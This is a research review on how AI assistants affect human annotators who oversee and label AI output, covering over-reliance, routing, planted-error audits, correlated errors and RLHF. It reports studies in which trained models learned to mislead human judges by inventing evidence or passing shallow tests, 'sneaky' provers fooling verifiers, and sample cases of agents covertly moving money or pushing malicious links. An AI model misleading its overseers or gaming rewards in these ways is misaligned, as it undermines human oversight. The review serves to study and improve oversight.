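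### Judging before seeing the advice

Another way to limit over-reliance is to show people the verdict only after they have given their own answer. Jain and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and others in which this reduced over-reliance. They suggest that people often accept advice because checking it takes effort. Someone who has to answer first can't avoid that effort by deferring to the verdict.

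People who answer first don't always keep their answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions and could then switch to an AI system's answer. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both available AI answers, and even very confident people kept their own answer just 38.1% of the time. Deferring mostly helped, since people alone got little more than a third of the questions right. Teams got 81.7% right, compared with about 75% for always choosing the team's best AI system for the question. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of answering first.

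Routing without assistance takes the same idea further, because people never see the AI's view and so judge independently. A developer could also combine both judgements on every item instead of choosing one. Agarwal and colleagues used the probabilities that people reported to estimate how accurate the best such combination would be, and found it hardly better than routing. On their task at least, asking people to judge items the AI was confident about would have been mostly wasted effort.

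### Why combinations often lose to the better partner

People and AI show complementarity, or synergy, when together they are more accurate than the better of the two alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 to see how common this is. It measures differences with Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, so that experiments with different scales can be compared.

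On average, people with AI did much better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than the better of the person and the AI ($g = -0.23$). The second result depended strongly on which of them was better to begin with:

| | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| Person better alone | $g = 0.46$ |
| AI better alone | $g = -0.54$ |

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks that used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy. In one, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In another, which involved classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and reached 90% with its help. People who are good at a task may also be better at noticing when the AI's advice is wrong.

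This helps explain why Jain and colleagues needed routing. The AI was the better judge over all the sentences, and assisted people didn't surpass it. Routing picked out sentences on which people were better, which is where the meta-analysis would predict gains. Routing also fits the meta-analysis's suggestion that researchers pay more attention to how people and AI divide the work. Only three of its 106 experiments had assigned separate subtasks to each in advance.

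Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference in the meta-analysis. This average may combine helpful and harmful effects like those in the fact-checking study, where an explanation could help on some sentences and hurt on others.

The overall finding has held up with newer AI systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI and again found that people with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone ($g = -0.35$). Dividing the work was associated with better results. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers made only small checks, so individual figures may be wrong.

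In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that such averages are too pessimistic because most experiments give people no chance to learn. The typical study in the 2024 meta-analysis had one session of about 30 items, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Among studies that showed people AI explanations, those without feedback had clearly negative synergy ($g = -0.31$), while those with feedback tended towards positive synergy ($g = 0.30$, though the uncertainty range includes zero). None of the studies directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between studies could explain the gap.

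If explanations are useful only when annotators also get feedback, developers need reference answers to provide it. They could train annotators on items that experts have already solved, but the annotators would then have to apply what they learned to harder items, where the AI may make kinds of mistakes they haven't seen.

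## Checking that people still catch the AI's mistakes

An AI assistant can raise annotators' average accuracy while making them worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose the assistant judges 1,000 items and gets 800 right. Working alone, annotators correctly judge 560 of those 800 items and 80 of the other 200, for a total of 640. With the assistant's help, they correctly judge 720 of the 800 and 30 of the 200, for a total of 750. Their accuracy rises by 11 percentage points, but they catch only 30 of the assistant's 200 mistakes, down from 80. All of the improvement is on items the assistant had already judged correctly.

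### Opportunity, risk and the perfect router

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define two quantities that make this visible. The *opportunity* is the share of items that people get right and the AI gets wrong. The *risk* is the share that the AI gets right and people get wrong. As before, let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, and let $r$ and $w$ be people's accuracy on the items it gets right and wrong. Then

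$$\text{opportunity} = (1-a)\,w, \qquad \text{risk} = a\,(1-r)$$

A perfect router would choose the right answer whenever either side had it, so its accuracy would be $a$ plus the opportunity. No method that picks between the two answers can be more accurate than this.

To measure these quantities, Shi and colleagues put together 3,957 items from eight datasets, most of them close to real oversight work. In some, the annotator decides whether a household robot should carry out a plan, or whether an AI agent has deceived its manager. In others, they check facts or choose the better of two replies. The study had 416 annotators, recruited online, and the human answer to each item was the most common of three votes. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the AI and no assistance for the annotators, the items divide like this:

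| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

The AI was right on 65.3% of the items and people on 62.5%. A perfect router would have scored $65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0\%$.

People and the AI shared many mistakes. People were right on 36.7% of the items the AI got wrong. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have been right on 62.5% of those items, and the opportunity would have been almost 22%. A second AI system would still have been less useful than people. On the items held out for testing, a perfect router between Sonnet and people would have scored 79.1%, compared with 74.9% for one between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, although people and Gemini were about equally accurate.

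Part of any such ceiling is due to luck. Two people who answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins will each be right half the time, and at least one of them will be right 75% of the time, but no real router could exploit that. On the dataset about choosing between two replies, Sonnet was right 53% of the time and people 46%, so a router may gain very little even though the ceiling is 70%. The eight datasets also aren't typical of an annotator's work, because Shi and colleagues only accepted tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, and a router has less room to improve on an AI system that makes fewer mistakes.

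### More agreement, fewer corrections

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance. In the first, Sonnet listed up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. The list was in random order and didn't show Sonnet's confidence, so that annotators wouldn't simply take its favourite. In the second, called subtask delegation, Gemini split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the others for the annotator. The bottom two rows of the table follow from the other results:

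| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtask delegation (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy, all items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Where the AI was right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
| Where the AI was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% → about 7% | 13.2% → about 8% |
| Ceiling for a perfect router | 78.0% → about 72% | 76.6% → about 71% |

With delegation, average accuracy rose by two points, but people no longer made about 40% of the corrections they had made alone. The same thing happened on the robot plans, where judging an unsafe plan safe has very different consequences from judging a safe plan unsafe. People recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans when working alone, 81.2% with candidates and 84.9% with delegation, although both kinds of assistance made them more accurate on safe plans.

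The candidate list was meant to help people notice a better alternative, but they seldom did. On questions about deception where Sonnet's top answer was wrong and the right answer was on the list, only 11% of people who chose from the list picked it. People working alone also got most of these questions wrong, so the list can't be the only cause, but it clearly didn't help.

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so the groups may have differed. Each kind of assistance also used a different model, so any difference between them could be due to either the method or the model. The assistants couldn't search the web, whereas the models that set the benchmark could on two of the factual datasets. This may help explain why candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on one of them.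 The "AI wrong" rows refer to the benchmark model's answers, which may differ from what annotators saw.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found a milder version of the problem. Participants saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on 122 test questions where the model had low confidence. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while majority-vote accuracy rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%. The AI alone scored 37.7%.

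| | Alone | With two suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The gain on questions the AI got wrong could be chance, and the suggestions mostly helped people accept right answers. The paper calls this pattern over-reliance, and people did adopt a suggestion 61% of the time when the AI's own answer was wrong. But they did no worse on those questions than people working alone, so there was no net loss of corrections. Some of the right answers they accepted were about long texts, where people could learn what to look for from a suggestion and then check it. On tedious logic puzzles, people seemed to rely on a wrong suggestion instead of doing the careful work they would have done alone.

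### When splitting a question loses it

The earlier study also tested a form of subtask delegation that gave people less control. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks on average and answered them. People had to answer the subtasks on which its confidence was below 0.8, which made up a fifth of the total. GPT-5-mini then combined everything into a final answer.

This worked on questions with separable steps, such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born, where someone can look up the year and then the election. On 20 factual questions, most of them of this sort, the majority answer was right 55% of the time, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the AI alone. Accuracy on reading-comprehension questions also rose, from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the AI alone also scored 62.5%. People were given almost none of those subtasks, so the gain provides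 little evidence about human oversight.

With delegation, none of the final answers on the deception test set was right. The set had 17 conversations or records of an AI agent's work, and people had to say whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. The majority answer of people working alone was right on nine of them, and GPT-5-mini was right on 14 when asked directly.

The model had split up the topic of the conversation instead of the question people had to answer about it. In one case, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening, and the ten subtasks covered weeds, groundcover and how to keep cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks covered things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks. GPT-5-mini was confident about all 14, so people didn't have to answer any of them. Even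 correct answers to every subtask would not have shown whether the agent was doing something it shouldn't.

With delegation, accuracy also fell from 50% to 8% on expert science questions, though there were only 12 of them. Many required satisfying several chemical constraints at once. On some, the AI was confident but wrong about the parts, and the final step gave no way to detect this. The programmers who benefited from decomposition could use test results to check whether the parts worked together.

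Shi and colleagues changed the method to keep the original question in view. The model had to explain how each subtask related to the question, and the annotator reviewed the final answer. On records of agents that might have sabotaged their task, people's accuracy was about 72% with this version, again the same as the AI's own, and 61% without help. This version avoided the earlier complete failure, but annotators were now mostly approving reasoning that the AI had laid out. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank.

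Subtasks can lead annotators to a wrong answer even when the AI's own answer is right. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain kind of musician and 60 years after a certain kind of producer. Gemini's own answer was correct, but the three annotators saw only its subtasks. Each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in and arrived at a different wrong director.

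### Why routing didn't recover the corrections

Shi and colleagues then tried routing each item to either people or the AI. They tested 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence measure, a way of adjusting the confidence, and human and AI answers. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each configuration after seeing the test results, routing averaged 0.3 points below people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

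Some configurations did help. Across all test items, the best rule for Sonnet and unassisted people scored 68.0%, one percentage point more than Sonnet alone. This is similar to the small gain in the DeepMind fact-checking study, but far below the ceiling of 79.1%.

To do better, a router needs some sign that the AI is wrong. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for the right one about 73% of the time, where 50% would be chance. The figure is 68% for Gemini's confidence and 64% for agreement among the annotators. Recalibration can make an AI's confidence match its accuracy on average, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same confidence.

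The signs were weakest on the three datasets about unsafe or deceptive behaviour, where corrections mattered most. On 39 items about unsafe robot plans, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so a router based on agreement kept its answer even though people would have corrected it. Shi and colleagues also tried a router that read the question and decided who was likely to do better. On these three datasets, both routers missed the same corrections, about 59% of those available. On the other five datasets, they both missed only 3–4%.

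*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* had found the same problem with GPT-5-mini. People were right and the AI was wrong on 85 of the 952 test items, but routing sent just nine of those 85 to people. On the deception datasets, none of the confidence measures did clearly better than chance, even though people and the AI had different strengths on those datasets. In conversations with a hidden agenda, people noticed attempts to get personal information out of a user, while the AI noticed technical threats such as suspicious links.

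Assistance makes routing harder. Routing already uses the AI's answer on most items, so it gains little when assistance makes people more accurate on items the AI gets right. Assistance still lowers accuracy on items the AI gets wrong. On those items, individual annotators with candidate answers plus routing were 7.2 points less accurate than unassisted annotators plus routing. With delegation, the loss was 1.7 points, which could be chance.

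### Planting errors

A developer can't fill in the table of opportunity and risk during ordinary work, because doing so requires reference answers. Natural mistakes also become rare as the AI improves. An easier check is to plant errors in the AI's output and see whether annotators catch them.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether people catch the mistakes of an AI judge of teaching videos. The AI scores videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and whether the pace suits the intended student. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos alone. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The instructions told participants to verify the AI's scores and not copy them, but didn't mention these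 changes.

The analysis used 26 planted errors, 9 of them too generous and 17 too harsh. Dong and colleagues left out eight others because people couldn't have verified them from the video or the experts had no clear consensus on them. They compared how much the experts agreed with the planted scores and with 80 scores that the AI had got about right. The AUC was 0.77, which means that if we pick one planted score and one sound score at random, the experts agree more with the sound one about 77% of the time. On unaltered scores, seeing the AI's view also reduced the experts' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points.

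Assistance can therefore improve accuracy without making people accept everything the AI suggests, at least when the conditions favour careful checking. Here the experts had to commit to their own scores first and then give an opinion on every AI score, more than a quarter of which the researchers had altered. Annotators on ordinary projects rarely work this way. The accuracy gain is also uncertain, because the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments, so scores that moved towards the AI's may look better than they were.

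Noticing an error is also different from acting on it, and Dong and colleagues measured the two separately. The difference matters in one item from Shi and colleagues' study, in which a trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips and told its manager about the tips. The reference answer was that this report was not deceptive, and all three unassisted annotators agreed. The three assisted annotators saw a candidate list with a reason for each side, and all of them called the report deceptive. They were less confident on average than the unassisted group, so they seem to have had doubts but deferred anyway.

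Planted errors, like the bugs that researchers inserted to train code critics, may differ from natural mistakes. For example, a score that is wrong by two points is probably easier to spot than a plausible misreading. Planted errors also measure little unless annotators review correct outputs too, because an annotator who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

### An assistant that starts to give wrong answers

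An annotator who passes a check in the first week may stop looking for the AI's mistakes by the tenth. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) tested this over a shorter period in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*. Their 917 participants answered questions about the Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submarine. In each of three rounds, they had three questions and three videos, all under five minutes long. Some also had an AI assistant that had processed the videos. For one group, the assistant was reliable in the first two rounds, but in the third it was instructed to give plausible wrong answers, which it did over 90% of the time.

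In that third round, people who hadn't watched the part of the video with the answer were right only about 20% of the time. They gave 45% of the answers about short videos and 60% of those about longer ones. People who had watched that part did much better, and were only 9 points (short videos) and 5 points (longer ones) less accurate than people who had watched it and had no AI.

Watching may not explain the whole difference, since participants chose whether to watch and the careful ones may have done so more often. But participants had no indication that skipping the video had become a worse choice. It had been reasonable with the reliable assistant, when people who skipped the relevant part were only 5 to 8 points less accurate than people who watched it.

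Annotators' confidence didn't indicate whether they had caught the AI's mistakes either. It averaged around 4.5 out of 5 in every condition, including among people who relied on the deceptive assistant. A developer would learn more by logging whether annotators opened the source.

### How to audit an annotation team

An audit needs enough items on which the AI is wrong. Suppose annotators catch a share $p_1$ of its mistakes alone and $p_2$ with the assistant. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of mistakes needed in each condition is roughly

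$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

For the fall from 36.7% to 20.6% that Shi and colleagues found with candidate answers, the formula gives about 120 mistakes. If the AI is right 95% of the time, finding 120 natural mistakes takes around 2,400 items with reference answers, so most audits will have to plant some. The formula assumes independent judgements, so ten annotators' judgements of the same planted error count as fewer than ten.

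Comparisons between assisted and unassisted people can also mislead. Shi and colleagues found that some of their unassisted data had about seven votes per question, while the assisted data had about three. This made unassisted people look better, because larger groups vote more accurately. In another dataset, their software had discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because of how people had typed them, but almost none of the delegated ones. This accounted for most of delegation's apparent advantage there. They also found a case that looked like over-reliance, but the annotators had been right to follow the AI and the reference answer was doubtful.

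A short audit that avoids most of these problems could go as follows:

1. **Build the test set.** Collect items with reference answers for each kind of task, including items on which the AI is confident. Save the AI's output exactly as annotators will see it.
2. **Plant errors.** Copy real past mistakes where possible, and include both false alarms and missed faults. Put some after a long run of sound output. Tell annotators that the work contains such checks, but not where they are.
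3. **Compare like with like.** Assign annotators at random to work with or without the assistant during the same weeks, and collect the same number of votes on each item.
4. **Split the results.** For each kind of task, report how often people accept the AI's right answers and how often they correct its wrong ones. Keep natural and planted mistakes separate.
5. **Look at how people worked.** Check whether they opened the evidence, and whether those who doubted a planted error also rejected it. Read a sample of the failures to make sure that the reference answer is right.
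6. **Act on a limit set in advance.** If corrections fall by more than the limit, change what the assistant shows or withdraw it for that kind of task, even if average accuracy has risen.
7. **Clean up and repeat.** Remove the planted errors from the training data, show annotators the ones they missed, and run the audit again with new errors whenever the AI changes.

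## Training a model on assisted judgements

An audit measures how well annotators judge a model's current answers. Training the model on their judgements changes its answers, and annotators who passed the audit may do much worse on the new ones.

### From a label to a trained model

If annotators with an assistant mark 1,000 answers as acceptable or not, and the developer fits a reward model to their marks, the model is trained on what the annotators approved, not on what was correct. Correct answers usually score well, but so do wrong answers whose faults neither the annotator nor the assistant notices. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI write that reward models trained on millions of human preferences can also pick up labelling artefacts and biases, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a preference for superficial style.

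Suppose 600 of the 1,000 answers are correct. Annotators approve 90% of these and 20% of the 400 wrong ones. That makes $540 + 80 = 620$ approved answers, of which 12.9% are wrong. After training, the model still gets 600 right, but annotators approve 40% of the wrong answers. Total approval rises from 62% to 70%, which looks like progress, but the share of approved answers that are wrong rises from 12.9% to $160/700$, or 22.9%.

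Training a model on assisted judgements can raise the share of its wrong answers that annotators approve, even if the annotators stay just as careful. Suppose that before training, 300 wrong answers had faults that the assistant usually points out, and annotators approved 10% of them. Another 100 had faults that the assistant misses, and annotators approved half. They therefore approved $30 + 50 = 80$ of the 400 wrong answers, or 20%. Training discourages the first kind of fault much more than the second. If 100 wrong answers now have the first kind and 300 have the second, annotators approve $10 + 150 = 160$, or 40%. A test on the original answers would still give a rate of 20%.

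Collecting new labels from the trained model doesn't solve this by itself, because annotators still approve half of the answers with hidden faults.

### More approval without more correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found something similar to this example with real annotators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models (seven billion parameters) on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a competition problem.

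For the story questions, they used one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general chat preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. Annotators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with annotators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one annotator and another.

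People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training. The 35 annotators for the story questions had three minutes each time and could consult the story. The ten programming students had ten minutes and could run the code. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases:

| | Stories, reward from judged arguments | Stories, reward from chat preferences | Programs |
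|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Annotators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. Annotators spent at least as long on the trained model's answers, so laziness can't explain it either. With the first reward, they did worse than chance.

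The story model had learned to invent or select evidence that people found convincing and to argue consistently for its answer, whereas the earlier model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The programming model's wrong programs often passed every test that the annotators wrote. On one problem, the trained model's program passed all the annotators' tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program failed at least one of the annotators' tests but passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Programmers had found separate functions very helpful in the decomposition experiments, so training on approval can remove the structure that assistance relies on.

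When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models improved, and they misled annotators far less. This suggests that the problem came from the imperfect reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

The models were small, and the annotators had no AI assistant. A good critic might have exposed the invented evidence, but Wen and colleagues note that most tests of assistance don't use such subtle, misleading errors. The programming result also comes from optimising against simple tests rather than people. It shows that a model trained to pass one shallow check can also learn to pass other people's, including tests it never saw in training.

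### Training for answers that are easy to check

A reward based on correctness has a different drawback. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correctness. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

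Kirchner and colleagues therefore added a reward for being checkable. A much smaller model, the verifier, took the place of a person during training, which went in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it should convince the verifier of a correct solution, and in the sneaky role it should convince the verifier of an incorrect one.
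3. A fresh verifier learns from a mixture that includes the prover's latest solutions, and the next round begins.

Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The reward that worked best was

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

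In the helpful role, a solution that scores 1.5 above average gets a reward of 1.5 if it is correct and -1.5 if it is wrong. Ordinary RLHF would reward it either way. Penalizing convincing mistakes is possible only because an automatic grader has the right answer.

Over the rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these were about as easy to judge as solutions from the model before training, and many more of them were correct. But the prover remained less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The sneaky solutions became harder for contractors to judge, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study may have been flawed.

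They also trained new provers to attack the verifiers, including some rewarded only for a high verifier score. Verifiers trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable until the fourth round. An attack counted as successful when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, so a model can learn to satisfy its verifier with answers that are mostly wrong. After one round of retraining, no attack succeeded against verifiers ten times larger, though the attackers were trained only to a limited extent.

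Training failed when the verifier was as large as the prover, possibly because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model. This is encouraging for human oversight, since people also fall behind the models they supervise, but people judged solutions only in the evaluations, not during training. Annotators most need help when the correct answers are unknown, and Kirchner and colleagues left training under that condition to future work.

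### Using debate as the reward

An assisted verdict can also serve directly as the reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested how accurate such rewards would be. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also saw the proposer defend its solution without a critic. The proposer was not assigned an answer to defend, so this is a fairer baseline than the usual consultancy.

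Debate gave better rewards in three of the five pairs of models. The judges in those pairs approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the example above, which had 400 wrong answers, a ten-point drop would mean 40 fewer wrong answers rewarded. Elasky and colleagues consider approving a wrong answer more harmful than rejecting a right one, because approval teaches the model to repeat the mistake, while rejection only withholds a reward.

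In the other two pairs, debate made no difference. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge often summarised the critic's objection without checking it. When one judge, gpt-oss-20B, was given a critic, the share of its correct verdicts in which it had checked the solution itself fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. With only five pairs, it is hard to separate these explanations from general differences in ability.

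The critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. A developer could therefore produce rewards with less work by using a single critique, at least on tasks like these.

All the judges were AI models, and nobody trained a model on the resulting rewards. The study shows that debate can improve labels on a fixed set of answers, but training might undo this improvement. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that better labels don't guarantee a better or more robust model.

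### Choosing an assistant from another model family

The hidden faults in the first example are most likely to go undetected when the assistant makes the same mistakes as the supervised model. If both treat two clients with the same name and birthday as one person, the assistant will not flag a database program that deletes the second client. Using an assistant from another company may not solve this, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

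*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as their capabilities grow.

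The pattern holds for recent frontier models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested AI judges on picking the better of two answers. On 400 such pairs, the average correlation between frontier models' errors was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Google models. It was only 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight models.

To see what this means for an assistant, suppose that it and the supervised model are each wrong on a share $p$ of the items, with an error correlation of $\rho$. Where the supervised model is wrong, the assistant is wrong too with probability

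$$p + \rho\,(1 - p)$$

If the assistant and the supervised model are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the assistant misses 10% of the model's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.42, it misses about 48%.

A small open-weight model's errors are more independent, but it makes more of them. The small models in this study were wrong about 34% of the time. Allowing for the different error rates, such an assistant would still miss about 44% of the supervised model's mistakes, and it would wrongly object to about a third of the right answers, compared with 6% for the frontier assistant. These figures are rough, because finding a fault in a long answer is a different task from choosing between two answers. But they suggest that a developer should measure how many of the supervised model's mistakes an assistant catches, rather than just pick an assistant from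 another model family.

Adding more assistants helps less than it seems to. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group of $n$ is worth, for an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, $\bar\rho$ was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority verdict was still the most accurate of any group on that dataset, at 93.3%. An annotator who sees all three agree may mistake this for three independent confirmations.

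A different kind of AI judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were correlated with those of so-called decision models from other vendors.

### When the help is convincing but wrong

Training can also make the assistant more persuasive. CriticGPT, for example, was trained on annotators' rankings of its critiques, and bugs were inserted into the code so that annotators could tell whether a critique had found a real problem. If annotators had no known errors to check against, they could give high ratings to critiques that only sound right, and training on those ratings would reward the assistant for producing them.

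In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint from the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford first posted in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared how well AI systems and people could change survey participants' opinions on British political issues in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. The study doesn't show how easily an AI system could persuade an expert, because the experts were the ones persuading.

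The amount of information the AI systems gave seems to explain much of their advantage. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages as short and slow as the debaters', the systems made about 12 claims and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants could barely tell when claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated with whether they felt their partner had lied ($r = 0.05$).

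The study did not test annotators, who are in a different position because their job is to find errors and they can often check a claim. But it still gives a reason to prefer an assistant that makes a few checkable claims over one that makes dozens, and to be suspicious when a new assistant changes more verdicts without catching more known errors.

### Test labels that favour the assistant

Assisted labels often end up in the test set too, where they can hide the problems described above. If the assistant influences both the training and test labels, a model that has learned the assistant's mistakes will look accurate.

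In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect with 410 annotators recruited online. In the main experiment, annotators tagged excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York with themes such as trust in community organisations. Five annotators read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked alone, while others saw themes suggested by an AI model.

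Without suggestions, the annotators' themes overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% on average. With its suggestions, the overlap was 81–87%, depending on how the interface displayed them. Annotators weren't any faster, but they felt more confident.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against each set of labels using F1, which combines the share of labelled themes a model finds with the share of its choices that are right. The same model scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels that its own suggestions had influenced. The distribution of themes also shifted, with "Basing decisions on data" appearing four times in the unassisted labels and 19 times in the assisted ones.

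The themes are partly a matter of opinion, and unassisted annotators often disagreed about them, so the assisted labels aren't necessarily worse. People might resist bad suggestions more on questions with a definite answer. But the test could no longer show whether GPT-4 was good at the task.

A test whose labels were influenced by one model may also favour other models. Schroeder and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 scored 0.62 against GPT-4's own labels, compared with 0.44 against labels from unassisted people. If an assistant from another company shares the supervised model's tendencies, labels made with its help will reflect them too.

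### What developers have published

In *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4*, published on 27 June 2024, OpenAI said it was "beginning the work" of bringing models like CriticGPT into its labelling for RLHF. The announcement gives no completion date. OpenAI warned that annotators sometimes make mistakes after reading false critiques, and that even an expert with AI help may be unable to judge an extremely complex answer.

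*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes in more detail how its developers collected preference data for a reward model. Annotators could use search engines and AI assistants, including specialised models for maths or code. They had to use a search engine for fact-checking, and for code they had an AI model run the program. They remained responsible for the final judgement. AI models then produced many more labels based on these human ones, so people judged only part of the training data.

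News reports from September 2026 describe stricter rules at OpenAI. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several contractors lost their work for using AI. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times Australia) reports that people who review other contractors' work may not use even Grammarly or AI translation. Mercor, which supplies annotators, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects.

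These bans don't rule out an approved assistant inside the annotation software, and the public accounts don't show whether OpenAI's annotators have one. Little is public about other leading companies. Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete* reports that Anthropic confirmed using human reviewers to improve Claude's answers, but this doesn't establish whether they have AI help. It is therefore unclear how much of the research on assistance has reached the labels that train commercial models.

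### Checks while training continues

A developer who uses assisted labels can have annotators judge a random sample of items without the assistant in every round. Schroeder and colleagues needed this comparison to measure how far the suggestions had moved the labels. Annotators must not secretly use AI on this sample, which the reports about contractors suggest is hard to guarantee. The comparison shows how the assistant influences annotators, but not whether their labels are correct. Wen and colleagues' annotators worked without an AI assistant, and the trained models still misled them.

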